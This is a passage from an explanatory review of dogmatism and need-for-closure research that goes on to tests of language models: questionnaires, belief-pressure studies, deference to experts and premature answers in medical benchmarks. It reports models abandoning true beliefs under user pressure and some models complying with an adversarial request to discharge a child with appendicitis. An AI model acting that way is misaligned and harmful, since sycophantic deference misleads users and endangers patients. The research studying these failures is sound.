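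Two of the averages are also probably swapped. McGovney reports that dogmatic students took 15.28 minutes to give up two beliefs and the others took 14.93, but these figures fit the total times only if they are reversed. If they are correct as printed, the difference shrinks from 1.6 minutes to 0.9.

The "highly dogmatic" students were not especially dogmatic either. Possible scores ran from −108 to +108, and the two high groups averaged +3.4 and −5.8, so on balance they neither agreed nor disagreed with the dogmatic statements. The experiment therefore compared undecided students with students who rejected those statements.

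Beech's later thesis at the same university, *The Influence of Dogmatism and Rigidity on Reasoning*, again found that open-minded students were better at putting the parts together and less rigid students were better at discovering them. But *Dogmatism and Problem Solving* reports that reversing the order of the hints strikingly changed performance. The hint that Joe was already moving east proved critical, so dogmatic people may simply have trouble using that one clue. The same study partly defends Rokeach, since using such an informative clue may require the openness to new information that he had in mind.

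### The Dogmatism Scale and its critics

The questionnaire behind these results went through several versions. McGovney used 36 statements, Koch's *Dogmatism* describes 66, and UBC Sauder's *Dogmatism Scale* gives 40 as the usual number. People rate each statement from −3 (I disagree very much) to +3 (I agree very much). The statements cover the parts of the theory, including the isolation of beliefs, the view of the world as threatening, and attitudes to the past and future. One statement divides people into those who are for the truth and those who are against it.

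Agreeing with any statement on Rokeach's scale counts towards dogmatism, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will get high scores. Davies (2005), in *Dogmatism and the distinctiveness of opposite vs. different cognitive systems*, notes that a widely used short form has the same fault. No pattern of agreement could count against the scale if we accepted the defence that a closed mind, which keeps its beliefs apart, ought to agree readily with sweeping and even contradictory statements. It is safer to word half the statements so that disagreement counts towards dogmatism, as the psychologist Bob Altemeyer did in his 20-statement replacement, the DOG Scale.

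Altemeyer (2002), in *Dogmatic Behavior Among Students*, also points out that answers to any two of Rokeach's statements correlate at only about 0.10 on average, against 0.30 for the new scale. A long questionnaire can hide this weakness. The reliability of a total score, meaning its expected correlation with the total from a similar set of statements, depends on the number of statements, *k*, and their average correlation, *r*:

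reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With 40 statements and a correlation of 0.10 between them, the reliability is 4 ÷ 4.9, or about 0.82. That looks respectable, even though any two statements have very little in common. Such weak correlations make it hard to find stable factors, because small differences between samples can change which statements seem to belong together.

Rokeach intended the scale to be politically neutral, and researchers disagree about whether he succeeded. Smith describes some who found that conservatives score higher on it and others who found that it measures authoritarianism in general. In Smith's own study of students, the Dogmatism Scale and the F-scale overlapped heavily, with a correlation of 0.71. But high and low scorers on the Dogmatism Scale wrote persuasive essays differently, while those on the F-scale did not. Smith did not find these differences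 in speeches.

Hood offers a reason to expect dogmatism to accompany some beliefs more than others. If a religion teaches that one text has absolute authority, a believer who accepts that teaching already has the structure Rokeach called closed. The correlation between dogmatism and religious fundamentalism would then be real rather than an artifact of the scale, and researchers could not fully separate how people believe from what they believe. Altemeyer's balanced scale still correlates at 0.50 to 0.65 with a measure of right-wing authoritarianism, so agreement bias can't fully explain the political slant.

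Rokeach has also been criticised for his treatment of middle scorers. He usually compared extreme scorers, and when he did include a middle group, its results were erratic. In *A re-examination of certain aspects of Rokeach's study on dogmatism* (1961), Huberman repeated several of the experiments with 17 high, 17 middle and 17 low scorers, chosen from 187 male students. Some of Rokeach's results with a block-design task held up, though less clearly. On a task of finding a shape hidden in a larger figure, low scorers differed from both other groups. The groups did not differ in their feelings towards their parents, which Rokeach had linked to dogmatism.

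Huberman concluded that dogmatism divides people into two groups, with low scorers in one and middle and high scorers in the other, rather than varying along a continuum. Groups of 17 are too small to establish this, because a gradual trend can easily look like a step in samples that small. The result fits McGovney's experiment, though, in which students with middling scores served as the dogmatic group.

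### Dogmatism in behaviour

Altemeyer dropped Rokeach's theory of structure and defined dogmatism as "relatively unchangeable, unjustified certainty". To test his DOG Scale, he looked for students who believed that God chose every word of the Bible and that it contains no contradictions. Thirty-one of them read the four Gospel accounts of the resurrection side by side, then a list of conflicts between the accounts, such as who went to the tomb and whether there were guards. The 17 who still insisted that there were no contradictions averaged 133.5 on the DOG Scale, and the 14 who conceded that there were some averaged 114.5. The average for all 781 students in the original survey was 78.0.

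Strength of commitment may explain much of this. Church attendance separated the two groups slightly better than the DOG Scale did. In completing the scale, the students also said whether any discovery could change their minds about the things that matter most, so they had partly predicted their own reaction.

Davies tested the separation of belief from disbelief with neutral words, which nobody has a reason to defend. People who memorise several short lists of similar words recall fewer words each time, but their recall recovers when a list differs in meaning. The size of the recovery indicates how different the new words seem to them. When the lists switched between favourable and unfavourable words, recall recovered by 82% among highly dogmatic students and 31% among less dogmatic ones. When they switched between fruits and flowers, the recovery was almost the same in both groups, at 62%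 and 59%. Dogmatic people seem to distinguish unusually sharply between opposites, but not between categories in general. Davies also cites several studies in which dogmatism was unrelated to measures of cognitive complexity, although Rokeach's account would suggest that dogmatic people think more simply.

Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues (2020), in *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, used an even more neutral task. Participants judged which of two flickering boxes contained more dots, rated their confidence, and could then give up 5 or 20 points for a clearer look. A correct final answer earned 100 points. More dogmatic people, as measured by a set of questionnaires that included Altemeyer's, chose the second look less often, which made their final answers less accurate. The effect appeared in 370 American adults and again in another 364, but information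 search accounted for only about 1% of the variation in dogmatism.

The dogmatic participants were no worse at the first judgement and no more confident in it. They differed mainly in being less likely to take a second look when they were unsure. *Rational inference strategies and the genesis of polarization and extremism* also reports that more dogmatic people searched for less information.

A box of dots involves no authority and doesn't threaten anyone's worldview, so Rokeach's theory gives little reason to expect these results. They look more like seizing, but people with a high need for closure are usually more confident after seeing less evidence, and Schulz and colleagues found no such increase in confidence. Dogmatism may include a general tendency to stop looking for evidence, separate from any wish to defend a belief.

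### Where the two theories part

Kruglanski's need for closure can apply to any question and changes with the situation. A person with a high need may become a rigid liberal or a rigid conservative, depending on which ideas are at hand. Rokeach's dogmatism, by contrast, is a property of a whole belief system. Davies called it an enduring disposition and knew of no evidence that a person's level changes, although Smith cites research in which scores fell over a college education. That change took years, whereas noise from a printer can change a person's need for closure within a single experiment.

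The theories have more in common in their accounts of motives. Rokeach's need to know resembles the need for nonspecific closure, because both lead a person to prefer any framework to none. The need to ward off threat resembles what Kruglanski calls a need to avoid a specific closure, such as the conclusion that one's church is wrong. Kruglanski treats these as motives that can vary independently, while in Rokeach's theory a single belief system serves both.

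The two theories differ most clearly over a trivial belief, such as which of two shops is cheaper. Kruglanski's theory predicts that someone who has settled the question will resist correction more when tired or hurried, and that a dogmatic person's system of beliefs doesn't affect this. If anything, the fact that a mistake would matter little should encourage freezing. Rokeach's theory predicts that dogmatic people will give up the belief about as easily as anyone else, provided no authority stands behind it. McGovney's dogmatic students behaved this way with their assumptions about Joe.

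If the contradicted belief is central, such as the belief that a scripture or a party cannot be wrong, Rokeach predicts that dogmatic people will resist strongly even when they are rested and have plenty of time. The belief supports many others, so giving it up would be disruptive and frightening. In Kruglanski's account, a belief's importance can either reduce or increase resistance. Fear of a serious mistake should make people more willing to reconsider, but a need for one particular answer, or complete trust in its source, should make them less willing.

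An experiment could test both accounts by contradicting people's trivial and central beliefs, with and without a deadline. Kruglanski's theory predicts that the deadline will increase resistance to both kinds of correction among people who have already made up their minds. Rokeach's predicts that dogmatic people will differ from others mainly over the central beliefs, with or without a deadline. Altemeyer challenged only a central belief and put nobody under time pressure, so the results can't show which account is right. Altemeyer also warned against assuming that people who are dogmatic about religion are dogmatic about less important things.

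## Questionnaires and tests of protected beliefs given to models

The easiest way to look for dogmatism or a need for closure in a language model is to give it the questionnaires psychologists use. Models readily rate their agreement with statements, and researchers can repeat the questions as often as they like, but it is much harder to tell what the ratings measure.

### Rokeach's scale in the AuAu benchmark

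Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, gave 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States 15 questionnaires on authoritarianism and related attitudes. One was the 40-statement version of Rokeach's Dogmatism Scale, which uses a seven-point rating scale. Each model answered every statement ten times in each of two formats. In the closed format, the model chose a point on the questionnaire's rating scale. In the open format, it reasoned in its own words, and three other models judged how far it agreed with the statement.

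The main results average agreement over all 15 questionnaires, so they don't rank the models by dogmatism. But Einwiller and colleagues also measured the internal consistency of each questionnaire, counting every run of a model as one respondent. Rokeach's scale had a reliability of 0.95 in the closed format and 0.86 in the open one. By the reliability formula given earlier, 0.95 implies an average correlation of about 0.33 between pairs of statements, compared with the 0.10 that Altemeyer reports for people. Taken at face value, the higher correlation means that dogmatism is a more coherent trait in models than in people.

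The apparent consistency of answers across the scale's statements may be misleading. The 170 respondents are really 17 models answering ten times each, so a few models with unusually high or low ratings can make all the statements appear related. The scale's agreement bias is also a problem, since a model that tends to agree with everything will look consistently dogmatic.

AuAu provides a check on this second problem. Two of its questionnaires measure belief in a dangerous world using nearly the same ten statements, five of which describe the world as dangerous and five as safe. For one questionnaire, the researchers reversed the scores of the "safe" statements, and the reliability was −0.20. For the other, they list no reversed statements, and the reliability was 0.89. If they scored the second as listed, the runs that agreed more that the world is dangerous also tended to agree more that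 it is safe. Einwiller and colleagues call the difference in reliability surprising, but a general tendency to agree or disagree would explain it. The same tendency could produce much of the 0.95 for dogmatism.

A single underlying trait also explained the answers to Rokeach's statements poorly. On a standard index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.95, the one-trait explanation scored 0.56 in the closed format and 0.58 in the open one. Some models' answers were barely stable. Averaged over Rokeach's statements, EuroLLM 9B, a small European model, gave its most common rating only 38% of the time, compared with about 32% for choosing at random among seven options. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave its most common rating 98% of the time.

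Einwiller and colleagues also compared the questionnaires with behaviour by giving the models 1,000 writing tasks on political issues and counting the responses that endorsed authoritarian views. Across 14 models, agreement in the closed format had essentially no correlation with this count (0.01), while agreement in the open format correlated at 0.65. The 95% confidence intervals are wide because there were so few models, at −0.47 to 0.61 for the closed format and 0.02 to 0.91 for the open format. These figures concern authoritarianism in general. Validating the dogmatism scores would require a task on which dogmatic models should behave differently, such as revising a belief, and AuAu doesn't include one.

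### What the statements take for granted

No published study seems to have given the Need for Closure Scale to a language model answering for itself. Studies that involve both AI and the scale generally use the scale to measure people. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) examines whether users with a high need for closure are less satisfied when an AI system refuses to answer. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) uses the 15-statement version to measure participants' desire for certainty.

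The closest research is on "digital twins", in which a model receives a real person's answers to many questions and predicts how that person would answer others. For *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions, including the 15 statements on need for closure. The model receives their answers to these statements as part of each person's description, so the answers are information about the person, not a measurement of the model.

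A twin may also fail to share the habits of thought that go with a person's answers. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used the same data to build twins with six models. Depending on the model, the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 effects found in the human participants. One experiment tested whether mentioning an arbitrary number would pull estimates of how many countries there are in Africa towards it, as usually happens with people. Twins built with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. A model that describes itself as someone who hates uncertainty may likewise show no tendency to seize or freeze.

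Some of the statements apply only to someone with particular experiences or feelings. One reads, "When I have made a decision, I feel relieved." People who agree are remembering decisions they have made and the unease that came before them. A model at the start of a conversation has no such decisions to remember, so its rating must have another basis, such as what people usually write about decisions. Another statement, about feeling uncomfortable when one doesn't understand why something happened in one's life, applies only to someone who has a life and can feel discomfort. A few statements describe behaviour that researchers could observe in a model. For example, one is about forming a view without consulting many opinions, and researchers can count the sources a model opens before it answers.

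Rokeach's statements have similar problems. "My blood boils whenever a person stubbornly refuses to admit he's wrong" assumes that the respondent can feel anger. Another is a wish to do something of great benefit to the world. Developers train models to be helpful, so a model may well agree, which counts towards dogmatism. A third is that it is often desirable to reserve judgement until one has heard from people one respects. Rokeach took agreement as a sign of dependence on authority, but a model might endorse the statement as ordinary advice to gather more evidence first.

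Training can change the answers too. Einwiller and colleagues tested Olmo 3, an openly documented model, at four stages of training. In the closed format, the three versions trained to follow instructions agreed with authoritarian statements more often than the version trained only to predict text.

An assigned role can change a model's answers even more. When Einwiller and colleagues added a hidden instruction to promote authoritarian views, agreement rose in 15 of the 17 models. Gemini 3 Flash's average rating in the open format rose by 0.98 on a scale from −1 to +1, although the model itself was unchanged. Roles can also have effects that researchers don't intend. Zhang and Ma point out that telling a model it is 65 years old may also bring in assumptions about retirement, health and income. A model told to play a decisive person might similarly take on the politics or profession it associates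 with decisive people.

### What would make a score meaningful

People who scored high on Webster and Kruglanski's questionnaire also showed stronger primacy effects, which was evidence that it measured more than self-description. A model's score needs similar support. Researchers could give many models the questionnaire, then show each a series of clues and compare its revisions with an ideal observer's. If the score measures something like freezing, high-scoring models should fall further short of the ideal observer's revisions once they have settled on an answer.

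This would take more models than the 17 in AuAu, because with 17 a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Using several versions of the same model would add scores, but closely related versions provide less information than independent models.

If a model is made a high scorer with an instruction such as "You can't stand uncertainty", it might both agree with the statements and answer hastily because it is playing a role. The resulting correlation would show that the model can play a part consistently. A better test would use the differences that already exist between models, without such instructions. It should also use a balanced questionnaire, as Altemeyer did.

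### Whether models protect central beliefs

Behavioural tests avoid the problem of self-description. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) asked whether models protect beliefs that much else depends on. They chose five: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They considered the Madrid belief the least central.

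The researchers began each conversation with a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, which the model rejected. They then tried to get it to accept a new commitment that conflicted with its answer. Sometimes they appealed to friendship and asked the model to trust the user rather than the texts it had learned from. At other times they argued that a system trained on data it can't check doesn't really know anything. They also used the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticised its way of arguing. None of these tactics included evidence about the facts in question.

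Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, and held five conversations for each model and belief. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgement in at least one of the five conversations. All 16 models gave way on all five beliefs. The older ones usually did so within 3 to 8 turns, and appeals to friendship or partnership were enough. Some of the newer ones, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, resisted such appeals but eventually gave way to the arguments about knowledge and the criticism of how they argued.

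These results show that a determined user could get a model to give up a central belief, but not how often that would happen, because a model that gave way in one of five conversations counts the same as one that gave way in all five. The researchers did not put the same pressure on unimportant beliefs, so they can't say whether the central ones had any extra protection. They cite earlier work by Kim and Thorne that did compare central and peripheral facts and found that models sometimes protected the central ones but often treated all claims as equally open to revision.

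The remark "you only learned this from data" would not change an ideal observer's view at all. Someone can say it just as easily whether the Earth is round or flat, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. The models that gave up their position therefore revised too much, which is the opposite of lock-in. Sokol and colleagues observed that models kept their position while they could answer the argument and withdrew it when they could not. People with a strong central belief often keep it even when they lose the argument, although nobody tested human participants in the same conversations.

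The beliefs in this study are also peripheral in Rokeach's sense, because they are facts learned from textbooks and not views about whom to trust. Dogmatic people can drop such beliefs when an authority they accept tells them to, but sycophancy is a simpler explanation of the older models' behaviour than dogmatism with the user as the authority. These users had no special standing and gained the model's trust just by asking for it, whereas dogmatic people are supposed to be hard to win over to a new authority.

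In one of the conversations, after GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat, it also explained that distant ships fade into haze and that the Sun circles overhead like a lamp. It had worked out some consequences of the new claim instead of leaving it isolated, which Rokeach wouldn't expect of a closed mind. The model may only have been telling a story, though. The researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers but couldn't detect pretence that the model didn't mention.

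The newer models' resistance isn't evidence of dogmatism either, because the study gave them no good reason to change their answers. It could detect models that gave up a belief too easily, but not models that held on to one too firmly. To test for dogmatism, researchers would have to present strong evidence against something the model treats as settled and check whether its answer changes.

### Whether an expert's word settles the question

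Rokeach thought that dogmatic people have trouble judging a message apart from its source. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested how much the source affects four models' answers, using 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three collections. Questions in the first collection were about a supplied passage, those in the second required several steps of reasoning, and those in the third called for moral judgements.

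In the first experiment, the researchers told the model that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The researchers invented these answers and made them right about half the time, whatever the source. In the second, they gave the model conflicting advice from a human and another model, and checked whether its answer differed from the one it gave without advice.

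| Type of question | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong models | Changes towards an expert | Changes towards a friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 36.5% | 16.0% | 91.2% | 39.8% |
| Reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 37.9% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% | 81.3% | 27.9% |

*Results from Bajaj and Tiganj. The last two columns include only answers that changed, and the alternative in each case was to side with another model.*

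Nine wrong friends had about the same influence as nine wrong models, so the experts' greater influence came from their label. This agrees with what Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found when they attributed false claims to credible sources. The figures for following wrong experts somewhat overstate the experts' effect, because the models got 10 to 12% of the reading questions wrong without any advice. The experts still caused wrong answers on roughly another quarter of those questions.

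Whether that is too much deference depends on how reliable one should expect experts to be. Bajaj and Tiganj could read the token probabilities of one model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. On reading questions where the nine experts were wrong, hearing their answer typically multiplied the model's odds on that answer by about 2,900, compared with about 10 for nine friends. An ideal observer would make the same adjustment if it thought each expert was right 71% of the time, independently of the others. Nothing in the prompt indicated that these experts were no more accurate than chance.

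The reading questions come closest to the error Rokeach described, because the model could check the passage. The models still kept to the right answer on most of them, as they did on the reasoning questions. If they had treated the expert as an absolute authority, the expert would have influenced them more. Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that the models have learned to treat the word "expert" as a sign of strong evidence, or to defer to expertise when a prompt mentions it. These results therefore show deference, perhaps too much of it, but not dogmatism.

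The second experiment measured changed answers, but it provides little evidence about freezing. The original answer came from a separate prompt, so the model had not committed to an answer before it saw the advice. Changes were also uncommon. With an expert on one side, the models changed about 7% of their answers on the reading and reasoning questions and 13% on the moral ones.

A closer test of dogmatism would have the same expert make two claims that can't both be true, and give the model enough information to notice the conflict. A model that merely defers to experts should then trust that expert less, while a dogmatic model should accept both claims and whatever the expert says next.

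## Tests of answering before there is enough information

Bajaj and Tiganj's models could check the passage before they answered, whereas seizing concerns what happens before there is enough information. Doctors have long studied a similar mistake called premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis or a plan before gathering enough information. For example, a doctor might blame chest pain on indigestion without checking the heart. A need for closure is only one possible reason for this mistake, so researchers can look for the mistake in models without deciding whether a model wants anything.

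Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models that newer ones have since surpassed. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on American medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They deleted the correct option from half the questions in each set. They instructed the models to choose the best answer or to abstain if no option was appropriate.

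The researchers also used written conversations that allowed open-ended answers. Of these, 861 came from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Another 191 were adversarial requests that physicians had designed to draw a model into unsafe advice. The researchers ran every test twice, the second time with a safety prompt that told the model to hold back when unsure.

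| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, no correct option | 81 → 65 | 78 → 53 | 55 → 48 | 64 → 42 | 75 → 29 |
| AfriMed-QA, no correct option | 82 → 66 | 74 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 68 → 47 | 73 → 34 |
| HealthBench | 25 → 19 | 45 → 38 | 34 → 28 | 21 → 16 | 24 → 16 |
| Adversarial requests | 59 → 51 | 91 → 82 | 77 → 62 | 74 → 54 | 90 → 76 |

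*Percentage of premature answers in the tests by Handler and colleagues, with the ordinary prompt and then with the safety prompt.*

### Whether a multiple-choice question forces a choice

With the ordinary prompt, the models picked a wrong option on 55 to 81% of the 250 altered MedQA questions and on 53 to 82% of the 245 altered AfriMed-QA questions. The exam format may explain some of these errors, because it implies that one of the options is right. The models could abstain, but they were not told that half the questions were faulty.

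That omission could matter a great deal. Suppose a model is 20 times as likely to find no convincing option when a question is faulty as when it is sound. An ideal observer that expected one question in 100 to be faulty, and found no convincing option, would put the chance of a fault at about 17% and sensibly pick the best option available. If it knew that half the questions were faulty, it would put the chance at about 95% and abstain.

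The safety prompt told models to abstain unless they were highly confident that an option was clearly correct. In the four models other than Grok 3, wrong choices on the altered questions fell by about 18 percentage points on average, while accuracy on the intact questions fell by only 1 point. These models must therefore have been able to distinguish the altered questions from the intact ones to some extent, even though they often answered the altered ones under the ordinary prompt. Grok 3 improved most on the altered questions but also got fewer of the intact ones right.

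Deleting the correct option leaves the description of the patient complete, so a doctor who recognises the disease should notice that the answer is missing. The altered questions therefore test whether a model will reject options that are all wrong, which isn't quite the same as waiting for more evidence.

Some models may fail to detect that the correct option is missing because they choose by comparing the options and can't work out the answer without them. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical questions with and without the options, and accuracy was roughly 24 to 40 points lower without them.

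### Patients who leave something out

The HealthBench conversations are closer to real uncertainty. On average, the five models answered prematurely in 30% of the 861 conversations. But 250 of these contained enough information, so a direct answer to them never counted as premature. The average works out to about 42% of the other 611.

The rates were highest, at 73 to 96%, when physicians judged that the patient had left out something important but saw no sign of danger. In possible emergencies they were 5 to 36%. Handler and colleagues infer that models respond to danger but overlook missing context. However, the marking required a model to ask for clarification in the low-risk conversations but to direct the patient to appropriate care in the possible emergencies. Part of the gap may therefore arise because models recommend a doctor more readily than they ask a question.

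In one low-risk conversation, a patient described recurrent hand tremors but gave little other detail. Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice before recommending a follow-up appointment. This may be poor medical practice, but Grok 3 listed many causes rather than seizing on one.

The prompts probably contributed too. The ordinary prompt asked for a "clear, direct" response, which discourages questions. The safety prompt told models to express uncertainty but didn't tell them to ask the patient for more information, so a model could follow it and still fail. This may be why the safety prompt reduced premature answers on HealthBench by only 4 to 8 points.

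Models can ask far more clarifying questions when prompted to. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework by Maximin Lange and colleagues that encourages models to seek context and express doubt. BODHI raised the rate of appropriate clarifying questions from under 8% to 97% in one model and from zero to about 74% in another. Lange's group has tested it only on written cases.

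The adversarial requests produced the worst results. Models answered 78% of them prematurely on average, but many of these answers look more like sycophancy than seizing. One request described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied, in some cases while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. A model that names the right disease and still writes the notes is deferring to the user.

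If all four tests measured one general tendency to commit early, the same models should do badly on each. But Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the altered exam questions and best on the adversarial requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the exam questions and second worst on HealthBench. Five models are too few to establish whether the tests measure the same tendency. GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, also graded the conversations, although a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, mostly agreed with it.

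### Stopping the search

A better test of seizing lets the model look for more information and records when it stops. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models this way on 20 invented cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, from the first appointment to the choice of long-term treatment. At every turn, a model could request one item, such as a blood count or a biopsy, or stop and give its diagnosis, the alternatives and a treatment plan.

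The models made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, which contained the genetic results that often decide the treatment. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 68% overall.

Webster's tired students also asked for fewer pages about a job candidate, but the models' behaviour can be explained without anything like fatigue. By the third round, the record of a case could exceed 10,000 tokens, and models tend to use long texts less well. Braitsch and colleagues also suggest that models learn mostly from complete case descriptions, which contain no examples of someone deciding what to find out next.

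Models that obtained more of the information were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. A stronger model may both ask more and diagnose better, so this doesn't prove that extra requests would have helped the others. Researchers could test this by giving a model the results it never requested and seeing whether its diagnosis improves. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) reports that models often diagnose complete cases well but struggle when they have to gather the evidence themselves, which gives some reason to expect an improvement.

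The early stopping was much less visible in what the models wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 checked 1,008 reasoning traces for errors and found them in only 8.8%. The most common were ending the search after one plausible explanation, accepting a diagnosis without enough checking, and fixating on a first impression. The check didn't count incomplete investigation as an error because the researchers measured it separately.

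### Keeping several diagnoses open

A differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, guards against premature closure by showing the doctor which tests to order. In the blood cancer cases, a model that considers only acute myeloid leukaemia has no reason to request the tests that would distinguish it from acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. Kruglanski and Mayseless's participants made the same mistake in their questions about architects.

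All 32 models were weakest at listing alternative diagnoses. They averaged 67% for the diagnosis and 44% for the alternatives. Braitsch and colleagues caution that the scores for the alternatives are less reliable, because doctors disagree more about which ones belong on the list.

A study by Arya Rao, Marc Succi and colleagues, which HealthDay (2026) reported in April, found a larger gap. They gave 21 models 29 cases in stages. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where Succi works, every model gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information. 2 Minute Medicine reports that every model failed on the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

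The 80% figure makes the models look worse than they were. The physician Peter Attia points out that any answer that wasn't completely right counted as a failure, and that accuracy on the differentials was around 75%. A model that named three of four expected conditions in every case would be 75% accurate but fail every time. The models' lists were incomplete, but they generally covered more than one disease.

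Models also often fail to preserve uncertainty expressed by other people. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) gave three models clinical documents in which phrases such as "possible pneumonia" showed how strong the evidence was. The models often kept the original expression of uncertainty less than half the time. This alone doesn't show a preference for certainty, because a model can also make a firm statement more tentative. Training may help models avoid answering too early. *The value of doubt* (Sui, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfiDx, a model that Zhou and colleagues trained to recognise cases with too little information for a definite diagnosis.

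### Exploration in a discovery game

In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had four models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two items at a time to discover new ones. About 1.3% of the possible combinations work. In 500 turns, people discovered 42 items on average, GPT-4o discovered 35, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 discovered 25 and 9. OpenAI's o1, which writes a reasoning trace before it answers, discovered 177.

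Good players look for items that lead to many others, such as "human", which leads to 83 new items, whereas "alien" leads to only one. The three weaker models gave almost no weight to an item's potential to produce new ones, and mostly favoured items they had seldom used. To find out why, Pan and colleagues examined the larger Llama's layers, the successive stages of calculation behind each token. The model's choice of item was most predictable from layer 1, while an item's potential showed up most strongly at layer 72. They concluded that the model chooses an item before it has taken its potential into account.

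When the researchers switched off the feature that tracked potential, the model gave potential even less weight, which is hard to explain if it had already made its choice by then. Every layer also works from the same text, so even a decision in an early layer comes after the evidence has arrived. The evidence from the scores that the model explores poorly is stronger than the evidence from the layers that it decides too early.

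Part of o1's high score may come from memory, since players have posted lists of winning combinations online. *DiG-bench* (2026) avoids this problem by using 70 new games that aren't on the internet. Google's Gemini did much better when the researchers gave it the rules, so discovering them was a large part of the difficulty. Newer models also seem to find it hard to discover rules, though not necessarily because they stop searching too soon.

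### Guessing at facts

The most recent models differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent firm, asks factual questions and allows models to decline. The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports this rate as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

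The formula behind the 59% leaves out every question the model got right, so the figure is not the share of all answers that are wrong. A knowledgeable model can have a high rate and still make few mistakes overall. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which lets readers work out the full breakdown for three of the models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
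|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

*Approximate shares of all questions, calculated from the figures of Artificial Analysis.*

Claude Opus 5.5 gave about eight times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Argon, but it also gave more correct ones, and its net score was slightly higher (48 against 46). If a test deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it gives for a correct one, a model should answer whenever it is more likely than not to be right. If the test deducts nothing for wrong answers, the model should always answer, and Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that most tests encourage guessing for this reason.

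A model may often answer without enough information because it is willing to guess or because it is falsely confident. A wrong answer given at 20% confidence is a guess, while one given at 90% shows that the model has misjudged what it knows. Only guessing resembles seizing, and the resemblance is limited because no further evidence is coming.

### An early answer may still be provisional

Suppose two models diagnose pneumonia from a cough and a fever, and a chest scan then shows no sign of it. One model withdraws the diagnosis and the other keeps it. Both answered too soon, and a test that ends with the first answer would give them the same score because it doesn't measure whether a model revises its answer after new evidence.

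Quick answers can be useful if the model treats them as guesses to check. In Rao and colleagues' cases, models that had drawn up incomplete lists still usually reached the correct diagnosis once they had all the information. The results were less encouraging in the blood cancer cases, where the models eventually corrected 34% of the first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, though some models corrected far more than others.

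## Experiments on whether a model sticks to its own earlier answer

The models that kept wrong diagnoses in the blood cancer cases may have done so because they had already written them down, or because they would have reached the same diagnoses starting over. To find out which, researchers have to compare a model that can see its first answer with one that can't. They can't do this with people, who remember what they said, but a language model has no record of an earlier answer unless the text is in its context.

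In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this difference to measure how much a model's first answer affects its second. The study, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, focused on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

Each trial began with a question about a city's latitude, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. Gemma answered about three-quarters of these questions correctly. The researchers recorded its answer and calculated its confidence from the token probabilities, rescaled to match how often Gemma was right.

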